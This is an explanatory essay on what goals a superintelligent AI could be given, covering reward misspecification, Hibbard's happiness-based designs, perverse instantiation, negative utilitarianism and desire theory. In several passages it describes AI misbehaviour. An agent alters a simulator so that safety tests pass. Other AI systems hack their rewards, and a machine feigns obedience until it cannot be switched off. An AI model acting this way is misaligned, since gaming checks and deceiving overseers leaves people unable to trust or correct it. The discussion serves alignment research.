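# Human wants and human good as goals for a superintelligent AI

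## Choosing a goal for a powerful machine

An objective is the goal by which a machine ranks outcomes and chooses its actions. A chess program's objective is to win, and the objective of a courier firm's software might be to keep routes short. A badly chosen objective is usually just a nuisance, because the machine can do little and its owner can change the goal. But a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at achieving goals across most domains, could bring about almost any outcome that its objective ranked highly, including outcomes nobody had in mind when choosing the objective.

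A powerful machine could be told to make people happy, to give them what they say they want, or to give them what someone else judges to be good for them. Doubts about giving a machine any such goal go back to the early decades of computing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire". Gabriel (2020) quotes this warning in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and then asks what "desire" should mean here. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, went further in 1984, writing that people like to think they know what they want and merely lack the words for it, when in fact their goals are themselves ambiguous. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reprint the passage in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*.

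Greater intelligence would not fix a bad goal. Muehlhauser and Helm use "intelligence" narrowly to mean the power to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which does not include modesty, honesty or openness to moral argument. A machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips would be very good at making them and would never conclude that there were enough.

### Why errors matter more as power grows

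Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train machines on a stand-in, or proxy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxy for today's large models comes from human ratings, labels from other AI systems, or automatic checks. Early in training, a higher score tends to mean better work, but under heavier optimisation the model starts to earn its score from superficial features that used to accompany good work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim at it.

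Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the main road slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the main road no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped car never finished their commute. Performance on the true aim fell as capability increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some threshold, with little warning. In one of the other cases,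 a version of the Atari game, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true aim.

Pursuing a flawed objective does not always end badly. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), raising a proxy's score can keep helping if very large errors in the proxy are rare compared with very large differences in real value. As extreme errors become more common, raising the score further first becomes useless and then harmful.

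Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a mathematical argument that the harmful case is the one to expect from a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective about outcomes. They begin with two robots. One acts at random, falls over and lies there. The other pursues an arbitrary objective with superhuman skill, and rearranges the world into something that may look nothing like the present one. Catastrophe, in their definition, is any result below a safety line that lies somewhere between those two levels of performance. They then ask how much a designer must tell the machine about what people value to keep it above the line, and prove a lower bound:

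bits of information needed ≥ D ÷ p

D grows with the difficulty of picking out even one safe outcome from all the possible ones. The quantity p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the most attainable outcome if it aimed for it. The designer does not know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly, about 1/p in number. The paper suggests that for a coding agent that runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to rank millions or billions of them.

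In one illustration, an agent managing an electricity grid must keep the number of outages low and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The harm comes from the agent's competence, since an incompetent agent could not have done either.

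The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other outcome. This is plainly untrue of human values, since anyone who knows that one house fire is bad knows something about the next. A second version lets the machine generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number stays very large. Both versions also assume that the designer fixes the objective once at the start. Marklund and colleagues propose relaxing that assumption by letting the machine ask questions and revise its objective as it goes. They also prove that a machine with suitably limited powers can do useful work with a crude objective. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a very powerful machine whose goal nobody can revise.

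### Three theories of well-being

Anyone who wants a machine to make lives go well needs an account of well-being, which is what is good in itself for the person whose life it is. Money is not part of well-being because it is good only for what it brings. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorted the rival accounts into three families, and philosophers still use that division.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, a hot bath after a cold walk is good for the walker only because it feels good. The theory is appealing because it is hard to see how something that never affects a person's experience could make that person's life better or worse.

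Desire theory is the view that well-being consists of getting what one wants. A runner who has wanted for years to finish a marathon is better off for finishing it, even if the race was painful. The desire must actually be fulfilled, so a runner who took a wrong turning and only believes they completed the course has not got what they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the theory's present dominance to welfare economics, where pleasures are hard to measure and compare but choices can be observed. The same entry raises an old objection that the theory reverses the relationship between wanting something and valuing it. People want to write a great novel because they think it worth writing, rather than the other way round.

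According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. A seven-year-old who hates reading lessons is still better off for learning to read. Critics call the theory elitist. Its defenders can include autonomy on the list, and can reply that a view about what is good for someone does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. On some readings, John Stuart Mill combined a demanding view of the good life with a strict ban on interference.

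In ordinary life the three theories of wellbeing mostly agree. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on all of them. Designers of a health service can rely on this agreement more than designers of a superintelligence can, because a health service chooses among fairly familiar lives. A machine that maximizes one quantity would seek out lives on which the theories disagree, if those lives scored highest. For example, it might favor lives full of pleasure that contain little the person wants or little that is worthwhile.

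### The parts of utilitarianism

A theory of well-being also leaves open what to do when helping one person harms another. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) divides it into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that how good a situation is depends only on people's welfare. Sum-ranking is the claim that we should combine their welfare by adding it up. Consequentialism is the claim that acts are right or wrong according to the situations they lead to.

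Each claim discards information. If two people's welfare is scored from zero to ten, welfarism reduces everything about their situation to a pair of numbers, say nine and one. Sum-ranking reduces the pair to ten, which is also the total for five and five, so it no longer matters who has what or how unequal they are. Consequentialism then judges every act by that total, so who did what to whom matters only if it changes the sum. Sen and Williams compare people on this view to petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption. A utilitarian can answer that friendships, plans and fairness affect how people fare and so count towards the total. Sen and Williams accept this, but object that such things then matter only for their effects.

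They also point out that utilitarianism, as a theory of public choice, seems to assume a supreme body that picks the best overall state of affairs for a whole society. They doubt that there should be one, since a state can work without a single centre of decision. Some utilitarians reply that their own principle might favour spreading power out. A superintelligence with a single objective could become such a body.

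One reason to take utilitarianism seriously as a goal is technical. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. Gabriel thinks that such systems will probably be easier to align with moral theories that tell an agent to maximise something than with theories of rights, which forbid some acts whatever the total. If so, choosing reinforcement learning already favours utilitarianism and similar theories.

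### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm built a thought experiment to test moral theories as goals for a powerful machine. An unstoppable genie, the Golem Genie, appears and says it will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce precisely throughout the universe. If nobody has a complete set ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone proposes. The choice cannot be undone. The genie is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what it is told. In one, a golem told to polish a dish polishes it until it is as thin as paper.

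Two properties make the genie dangerous. Superpower means it can reshape reality by methods so efficient that they confound human expectations. Literalness means it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, with no common sense to fill the gaps. A genie with hedonism as its moral code might fill the universe with tiny minds in endless bliss. For centuries philosophers have answered each consistent moral theory with a case in which it gives a repugnant verdict, and a genie following that theory would turn the harmless thought experiment into reality.

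Muehlhauser and Helm offer this as a prompt to intuition and concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. Since 2012, literal obedience has also come to look less inevitable. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out in ordinary prose the values the AI company intends for its Claude models, and the company trains the models on it. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons, so that a model can apply broad principles in new situations, and keeps fixed rules for a few especially high-stakes matters. A system trained like this will not misread a request and polish a dish until it is paper-thin. But the company also warns that training is difficult and that a model may not always behave as the document describes. A machine can understand what people mean while its training has rewarded something slightly different, and it may then pursue exactly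 what was rewarded.

### Six things a machine could follow

A machine that understands its user could still use that understanding in more than one way. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, and a single request shows how they differ. Suppose a woman who has smoked for twenty years, and has twice tried to quit, asks the machine for cigarettes.

| Target | What the machine does, in general | What it does for the smoker |
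|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Brings cigarettes, in whatever number and by whatever means satisfy the words |
| Intentions | What she means it to do | Buys one packet of her usual brand |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Sees that she buys a packet every day and keeps the cupboard full |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Brings cigarettes only if she would still want them with the risks clearly in view |
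| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Probably withholds them and helps her to stop |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Depends on the principle: perhaps brings them, but not for use beside a sleeping baby |

Hardly anyone defends the top row, following instructions literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and Gabriel's modern example is an AI player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled for points and never finished the race. Intentions are better, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. The machine can observe revealed preferences, but many different motives fit the same behaviour. A woman who smokes a packet a day may love smoking or may dread withdrawal.

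Parfit imagines someone offering you a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense desire for another dose every morning. Going without is painful, but supplies are free and unlimited. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength, then the addiction makes your life go better, because it adds a strong and easily satisfied desire every day. Parfit found this implausible and gave authority to "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or a large part of it, considered as a whole. The smoker's two attempts to stop may be evidence of such a preference, or they may reflect a bad month and pressure from a doctor.

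One proposed solution is to follow a person's informed preferences, which are what she would want if she understood the facts. Gabriel objects that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including self-destruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a subtler problem. Suppose she would want nicotine patches if she were fully informed, but doesn't want them now. Giving her patches satisfies no desire she actually has. Anyone who says the patches benefit her anyway has abandoned desire theory for an objective list theory, and is using her hypothetical desires only as a guide to what belongs on the list.

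Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests than about most of the alternatives. Widespread accounts of interests include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. But the smoker's request sets health against autonomy. Interests also leave out what people owe each other, since theft may be in the thief's interest. For such reasons Gabriel favours the last row, moral principles that leave room for personal direction within certain limits. This raises the questions of which principles to use and who has the right to pick them. Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A matter of principle?* (2025) that telling a machine to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance. An abstract that the University of Oxford posted for a talk on the same argument proposes fair processes for choosing the principles, so that people with different beliefs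 about value could accept the result.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whose preferences, goals or well-being an AI system should follow, and whether anyone besides the user should count. If the machine brings the smoker her cigarettes, it relies on her judgement tonight. If it brings nicotine patches because she would choose them with a clearer head, it relies on a prediction about a state of mind she may never reach. If it refuses, it relies on the judgement of whoever decided that her health matters more than her choice. If she disagrees with the machine, she can still walk to the shop and buy cigarettes herself. A superintelligence might leave people no way to overrule it, so its designers would have to decide beforehand whose judgement of a good life it should serve.

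## Maximising happiness or minimising suffering

Happiness is the obvious first candidate for a machine's objective. It has some place in all three theories of well-being, and for a hedonist it is the only thing that makes a life go well. A machine that pursues it needs a measure of happiness, a way to predict how each action would change that measure, and a rule to take the action that scores highest. People use rough measures like this all the time without much harm. For example, a hospital manager who has to cut complaints will probably improve the food. The manager could also hide the complaint forms, but the nurses would notice and most managers would be ashamed to try, whereas a superintelligence might go undetected and feel no shame.

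### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early and unusually concrete proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He wanted to give machines emotions rather than fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer does. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the recogniser into more powerful machines as a permanent source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would value those predictions too.

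Hibbard himself warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since this would raise the average. He recommended a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described another danger in a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006. A network trained to recognise smiling faces might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley, and a superintelligence that took its rewards from that network might then fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that this machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence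 could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is much easier than knowing which of them to count. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, a number nearly 20,000 digits long. A concept such as "smile" classifies each of those images as a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the concepts that remain. A million examples therefore leave an enormous number of concepts that agree about every training picture but disagree about other pictures. Some of these concepts count the molecular smiley as a smile. Nothing in the training pictures shows that this is a mistake, and it is obvious to Hibbard only because he knows what he wants the machine to do.

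Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he admits may not be true. In the story, a US Army neural network was trained to spot camouflaged tanks and passed its builders' tests, but did no better than chance at the Pentagon. The builders had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

The huge number proves less than it seems to, because no real learning system treats all those concepts as equally likely, and a good one may generalise much as people do. But accuracy on familiar faces still doesn't guarantee accuracy on objects that nobody has made yet, and a superintelligence looking for high scores would make such objects. Yudkowsky also considers a recogniser that agrees with Hibbard about every possible human expression. While the AI using it was weak, it could get smiles only by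 pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once the AI was strong enough, it could wire a face into a permanent smile and mass-produce copies.

By then Hibbard had revised the design. In a 2004 version, one learning process would recognise humans and their happiness, and would improve whenever the people it recognised agreed with its judgements. Another would choose actions and be rewarded for human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would make things that were easy to produce and that it classified as people agreeing.

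Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, eventually admitted to a mistake, though not the one Yudkowsky had alleged. The machine could earn its reward most easily by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley argument was wrong, but called it moot. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, then offered a repair. Under the earlier approach, the score of a possible future came from the people living in it:

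score of a future = average rating its inhabitants would give it *then*

In the repaired version, the machine builds detailed models of the people alive today, lets each model explore a simulation of the future, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1:

score of a future = average rating today's people would give it *now*

Suppose the machine could rewire a man so that he loved lying on the floor. Afterwards he would rate his life at 1. His present self might rate the same scene at 0.05, so a machine scored by his present self would gain nothing from the rewiring.

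Hibbard also dealt with his earlier worry about killing unhappy people. If four people rate a future at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.7. Without the fourth person, it would be about 0.87. Hibbard keeps the dead in the calculation with a rating of zero, so killing the fourth person would lower the average to 0.65.

This seems an improvement, but the repaired machine no longer maximises happiness. People can rate a future highly because it is fair or because their religion survives in it, even if its inhabitants are not especially happy. Hibbard hopes that people will use AI to add meaning to their lives through scientific discovery and avoid what he calls "a hedonistic dead end".

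### Patching the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases in which a machine achieves the goal its programmers gave it by a method they did not foresee and would never have accepted. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) works through a series of goals and fixes, which John Danaher summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The programmers first ask the machine to make people smile. It paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, because this is easier than writing good jokes. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with the face, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls the face. They then ask it to make people happy instead, and it implants electrodes that continuously stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

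*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why such patches keep failing. Hibbard's original machine is built to maximise the number of human-shaped things that look happy. Its goal ignores their size and moral importance. In ordinary life this omission is harmless, because nearly everything that smiles like a human is a human of normal size. But with a fixed stock of material, halving the size of each smiling object doubles the number of them. The machine therefore shrinks them as far as it can, and very small, simple imitations of people are unlikely to feel anything. Soares expects huge numbers of simple animatronic figures. Each ban rules out one way to get a high score, and the machine then uses the easiest way left. If the programmers insist on real humans, it may drug them, and if they ban drugs, it may act on the brain directly.

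Designers also overlook solutions they have no reason to imagine. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on its own circuit board into a crude radio and amplified the signals from nearby machines.

Patching often works well enough in human affairs. Tax authorities close loopholes every year after accountants find them, and the state survives in the meantime. In Bostrom's cases, however, the machine is already too powerful to correct when the loophole comes to light. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists the lack of a second try among the features of such failures. Being able to test a machine safely at every level of power would put a developer in a much better position, but Bostrom doubts that testing would help, since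 a machine might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Danaher is unsure how seriously to take such remote possibilities, and suggests that they may or may not become likely once very advanced machines exist.

### Pleasure in the brain

A programmer could try to define pleasure in terms of the brain rather than smiles and other outward signs. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a neuroscientific account in which small brain regions called hedonic hotspots, some of them in the ventral pallidum, add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. On this account, pleasure is not itself a sensation, so the taste of chocolate and the pleasantness of that taste would be different patterns of neural activity.

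If that is right, a machine could maximise human pleasure without improving anything else. It could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the strongest possible gloss to every sensation, so that even a toothache felt wonderful. Or it could restructure people's brains to get the greatest pleasure from one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

A broader definition would count anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. Under that definition, human bodies are an inefficient way to produce reward. The machine could build trillions of tiny digital minds and set each one's reward signal to the highest number it could hold. If the goal specifies felt pleasure, the minds must be able to feel it, and the result is the Golem Genie's universe of tiny, blissful minds.

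### Minimising suffering

Perhaps the trouble comes from trying to maximise a good thing. Minimising suffering at least has a natural stopping point at zero. Negative utilitarianism, in its simplest form, holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, with no credit for happiness. In 1945 Karl Popper urged governments to concentrate on avoidable suffering. This is sensible as advice to a government, because it directs attention to hunger and untreated pain, where people can agree on what to do.

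Muehlhauser and Helm think that a superintelligence with the goal of minimising human suffering would look for a way to kill all humans painlessly. The philosopher R. N. Smart made essentially the same objection to minimising suffering in 1958. An empty world would score better than any inhabited one, however happy its people, because any world with people in it will contain some suffering, even if it is only a child's grazed knee. The killing need not cause terror or grief, since a powerful enough machine could kill everyone at once and without warning.

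A negative utilitarian could add a rule against killing. The machine might then keep everyone under permanent anaesthetic and prevent any more births. A more promising change is to let happiness count for something, but to count each unit of suffering *k* times:

value of a world = happiness − (*k* × suffering)

Suppose a world contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness. If *k* is 3, the world's value is 40, which is better than nothing. If *k* is 10, its value is −100, and a machine following this formula should end it. A modest *k* therefore ranks the present world above an empty one. But tiny minds that feel constant bliss and no pain score well whatever the value of *k*, so the machine would still have reason to replace humanity with them. Ordinary utilitarians face the same problem, and they cannot use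 Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism without explaining why replacing everyone is better than killing everyone.

### Bad measures and unwanted happiness

Some of these scenarios involve no happiness, though they often appear together as warnings about it. A galaxy of molecular smileys or a room full of grinning animatronics makes nobody happier. A man whose face is paralysed into a smile may be in despair. A digital reward signal is only a number, and raising it may involve no feeling. A hedonist can condemn these outcomes as strongly as anyone else, because the machine has maximised a bad measure of happiness instead of happiness itself. Better measurement might, in principle, solve the problem.

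A harder case for hedonism is an AI that puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres or makes every sensation feel glorious. The AI has measured happiness correctly and produced an enormous amount of it, but most people are still appalled. If hedonism is true, these people have better lives than anyone has ever had, even if they just lie on the ground. A hedonist has to accept this or find some hidden loss of pleasure.

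The universe of tiny minds also depends on the part of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for each individual, and it does not imply that anyone should replace one person with a trillion happier beings. A hedonist about well-being could still think that existing people have a right to go on living. Similarly, the view that pain is bad for people does not imply that anyone should prevent it by causing human extinction.

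### The experience machine

Robert Nozick designed a test of whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You might believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know you were there. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He expected readers to refuse, and thought they would have good reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

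If pleasure were all that mattered, people would lose nothing by plugging into the machine, so refusing looks like evidence against hedonism. But people might also refuse because they fear that the machine will break down, because their children need them, or because they prefer the life they already have.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the last of these explanations in a study of university students published in 2010. He reversed Nozick's question by asking them to imagine learning that all their experiences so far had come from an experience machine, to which they had been connected by mistake. They could stay connected or leave for their real life. When told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay, and half did so when told that they were really multimillionaire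 artists living in Monaco.

If the students who read De Brigard's story had cared above all about contact with reality, many more would probably have chosen to leave for Monaco. Attachment to a familiar life explains their answers better. But the study does not show that they cared only about pleasure. The simulated life in the story was the student's own ordinary life and promised no extra pleasure, so a student who chose to stay may have been thinking of friends and family.

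Dan Weijers tried to remove more of these distractions in a study published in 2014. In a version close to Nozick's, 84 per cent of his participants would not connect. He also wrote a scenario about a stranger who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of the stranger's most enjoyable experiences have come from the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on anyone else, assume that the machine worked perfectly, and say what would be best for the stranger himself. In this scenario, 55 per cent chose the machine.

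So a large part of the usual refusal seems to come from features of Nozick's story that have nothing to do with the value of reality. This seriously weakens the refusal as a refutation of hedonism. But 45 per cent of the participants still thought the stranger would be better off in reality, even though the familiar life, the unreliable machine and the needs of other people were no longer reasons to think so. Surveys of students can show how much an argument should rely on everyone having the same reaction, but they cannot settle what is good for people.

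Hedonists can also argue that people dislike illusion, even when a philosopher stipulates that it will do no harm, because they formed their intuitions in a world where false beliefs usually lead to pain eventually. Nobody has any experience of trillions of minds or of bliss that never fades, so disgust at such a universe may be no better a guide than the disgust people once felt at surgery.

Doubts about hedonism also arise in ordinary cases, which weakens that reply. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children used him and his colleagues only pretended to admire him. Many people think his life went worse than that of a man with the same feelings whose family really loved him. The story involves no technology, and most people know of someone who has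 been fooled for years. A hedonist can still say that we are imagining the pain the businessman would have felt if he had found out. But the case for hedonism also relies on an intuition, that nothing can harm a person without affecting their experience. It is hard to see why we should trust that intuition but not the one about the businessman.

This uncertainty gives a designer reason to wait. If hedonism is false and a machine has already rewired everyone, nobody may be left who wants to undo it. A committed hedonistic utilitarian will answer that waiting could forgo an astronomical amount of pleasure, so even a small chance that hedonism is true can outweigh everything else in the calculation. But that answer assumes that one should add up pleasures across trillions of new minds, which is part of what is in dispute.

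Hibbard's repaired machine would have the same problem. It would show each simulated person a possible future and ask for a rating, which is close to what De Brigard and Weijers did with their students. The ratings would probably depend on how the machine presented the future and on what the person was used to.

### Knowing what people meant

Many people find all these stories silly for a simpler reason. They think a superintelligence would surely know that nobody who asks for happiness wants electrodes. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes this objection at length. Loosemore argues that we would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by keeping everyone in bottles, and finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

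Loosemore suggests that a machine could contain code that checks its plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why it would do so before checking with them, if its instructions were to check first. He also points out that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning was fallible, because its concepts would have vague boundaries, its knowledge would be incomplete, and it would have to cut its calculations short. When the programmers told it that the dopamine drip was a terrible mistake, it ought to take this as evidence that something had gone wrong.

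Loosemore blames the scenarios on an old picture of AI, in which a logical reasoner works from explicit goal statements. He prefers designs in which a great many weak constraints act together, so that no single badly written line can control the whole system. He notes that human beings, of whom there were about seven billion when he wrote, are working examples of this design, and that no working example of the logical reasoner existed.

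His point about design has held up, since today's language models are large neural networks and nobody writes their values into them as a list of logical statements. His point about fallibility is weaker. A machine that is wrong about the boiling point of water has a reason to correct itself, because its belief does not match the world, but an objective is not a belief about the world. The machine could agree that its programmers had made a mistake in writing its objective and still rank every outcome by it. Bostrom makes this reply in the book that Danaher summarises. The machine may understand that its programmers did not mean electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy, and their intentions matter to it only as far as knowing them helps it do that. It might even study those intentions to look obedient until the programmers could no longer switch it off.

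Soares draws a comparison with evolution, which made sex pleasurable because sex led to children. People have understood since Darwin what evolution was selecting for, but they want something else, so they keep using contraceptives without feeling that they have misread their instructions.

This leaves open how often training will produce such a gap, and the evidence on that has changed a good deal since 2014. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett discusses whether researchers at MIRI should have become more hopeful after GPT-4, a language model from 2023, turned out to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He is careful not to claim that they thought machines would never understand human values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes much further. He argues that language models absorb human values along with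 human knowledge, because the texts they are trained on contain both. He also argues that the models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts, so we should not expect them to be intelligent without also having human values.

Conveying the ordinary meaning of "happy" to a machine is easier now than it was in 2001. If someone asks a current model to plan a happy birthday for a lonely grandfather, it will suggest inviting his friends, without needing a special rule against making him happy through brain surgery. But the human texts that models learn from also contain fraud and cruelty. A model that can write a convincing swindler has learned how swindlers think, and whether it acts like one depends on something further. Developers supply much of that through later training, often with rewards based on imperfect measures. Heylighen accepts that machines exploit such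 measures and concludes that the real challenge is to make sure models apply the ethical values they have learned.

A developer could also replace Hibbard's smile detector with a language model, describing a possible future to it and asking whether the people in that future were truly happy. The model would reject molecular smileys. But a superintelligence seeking the highest score would search through all the futures it could bring about, including any that the model wrongly rated as happy. How much this matters depends on how hard the superintelligence searches and whether people can step in when the model makes a mistake.

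Suppose the developers succeed in giving the machine the goal of doing what they meant by "make people happy". They probably meant something definite about lonely grandfathers, but they are much less likely to have decided whether a contented life in a simulation counts, or how many blissful digital minds would make up for the loss of one human being. Weijers's participants divided almost evenly over what was best for one stranger, and the developers might divide the same way if the machine asked them that question.

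## Granting stated wants

A machine could let each person decide what makes their life go well. Somebody who wants a quiet life would get one, and somebody who wants to ski across Greenland would get a sledge and a reliable weather forecast. The designers would not have to decide whether happiness is all that matters, because the machine would only have to find out what people want and bring it about. According to desire theory, well-being consists of getting what one wants. If that is true, granting people's wants is also the most direct way to benefit them.

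### The case for deference

People usually know more about their own lives than anyone who might advise them. A nurse choosing between two jobs knows that she sleeps badly after night shifts, that her father will need more help next year, and that she cannot stand one of the managers. A stranger would have to ask about all of this and might not know what to ask.

The economist John Harsanyi turned deference into a principle, which he called preference autonomy. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), the philosopher Chris Heathwood quotes Harsanyi's view that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Heathwood defends desire theory himself, partly by drawing on an idea from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton held that whatever is good in itself for a person must be something that person would find attractive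 to some degree, at least if rational and aware. For example, if a man has heard a great deal of opera and finds all of it dull, it is hard to believe that a lifetime's supply of opera tickets would do him any good.

Railton's requirement implies that something can benefit people only if it could appeal to them, but not that everything that appeals to them is a benefit. Because the requirement concerns what would appeal to people if they were rational and aware, it also allows that a present want may be a mistake. Someone who believes in an objective list could accept that knowledge and friendship meet the requirement, since almost everyone wants both. Heathwood responds by imagining a strange person who truly has no interest in friendship. He finds it at least as plausible that friendship would do this person no good as that it would.

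Deference also treats people's lives as theirs to direct. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant describes a painter whose poverty and constant rejections make her miserable. She would be happier as an accountant, but she believes that her life goes better if she keeps painting. A machine that maximised happiness would steer her towards accountancy, and many people would think it had wronged her, or at least misunderstood her. Plant finds the case appealing too, but he rejects the view that people are the final authority on how well their lives are going.

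### Fred and the boxes

What people ask for can differ from what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't get him the diamond he wants.

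Yudkowsky offers several reasons for thinking that handing Fred box A doesn't help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and named A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. All of these reasons favour box B in this story, but in other cases only some of them may apply. If Fred never opens box A, for example, he will feel no disappointment or regret, but like the runner who took a wrong turning, he still won't have got what he wanted.

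The helper also has to decide what to do about Fred's mistake. Yudkowsky's list of options includes advising Fred to ask for B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him B, secretly moving the diamond into A, destroying A with a flamethrower, and letting him choose wrongly so he is more careful next time. Opening the boxes leaves the decision with Fred. Secretly moving the diamond satisfies both his request and the want behind it, but leaves him with too much faith in his own guesses. His desire for a diamond does not settle which option he would prefer. He presumably also has wants about how people should treat him, and a machine would need to know those too.

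### Wants that rest on mistakes

Most desire theorists can set aside Fred's desire for the box because they count only what people want for its own sake, and he wanted the box only as a means to the diamond. Heathwood's cherry pie example is harder for them to answer. A man badly wants to eat a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, but he doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If getting what he wants is always good for him, then eating the pie is good for him, which seems absurd.

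The usual repair is to count only what people would want if they were fully informed. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that the theory needs no such repair, because a thing can be good in itself and still bad overall. He uses the example of a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river. If we compare only the next few minutes, before any sickness starts, the man who drinks is better off than the man who stays thirsty. The harm comes later, and the theory can count that harm as a large number of frustrated wants. In its simplest form, it gives each want a value equal to its strength and adds them up:

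value of a life for the person living it = strength of wants fulfilled − strength of wants frustrated

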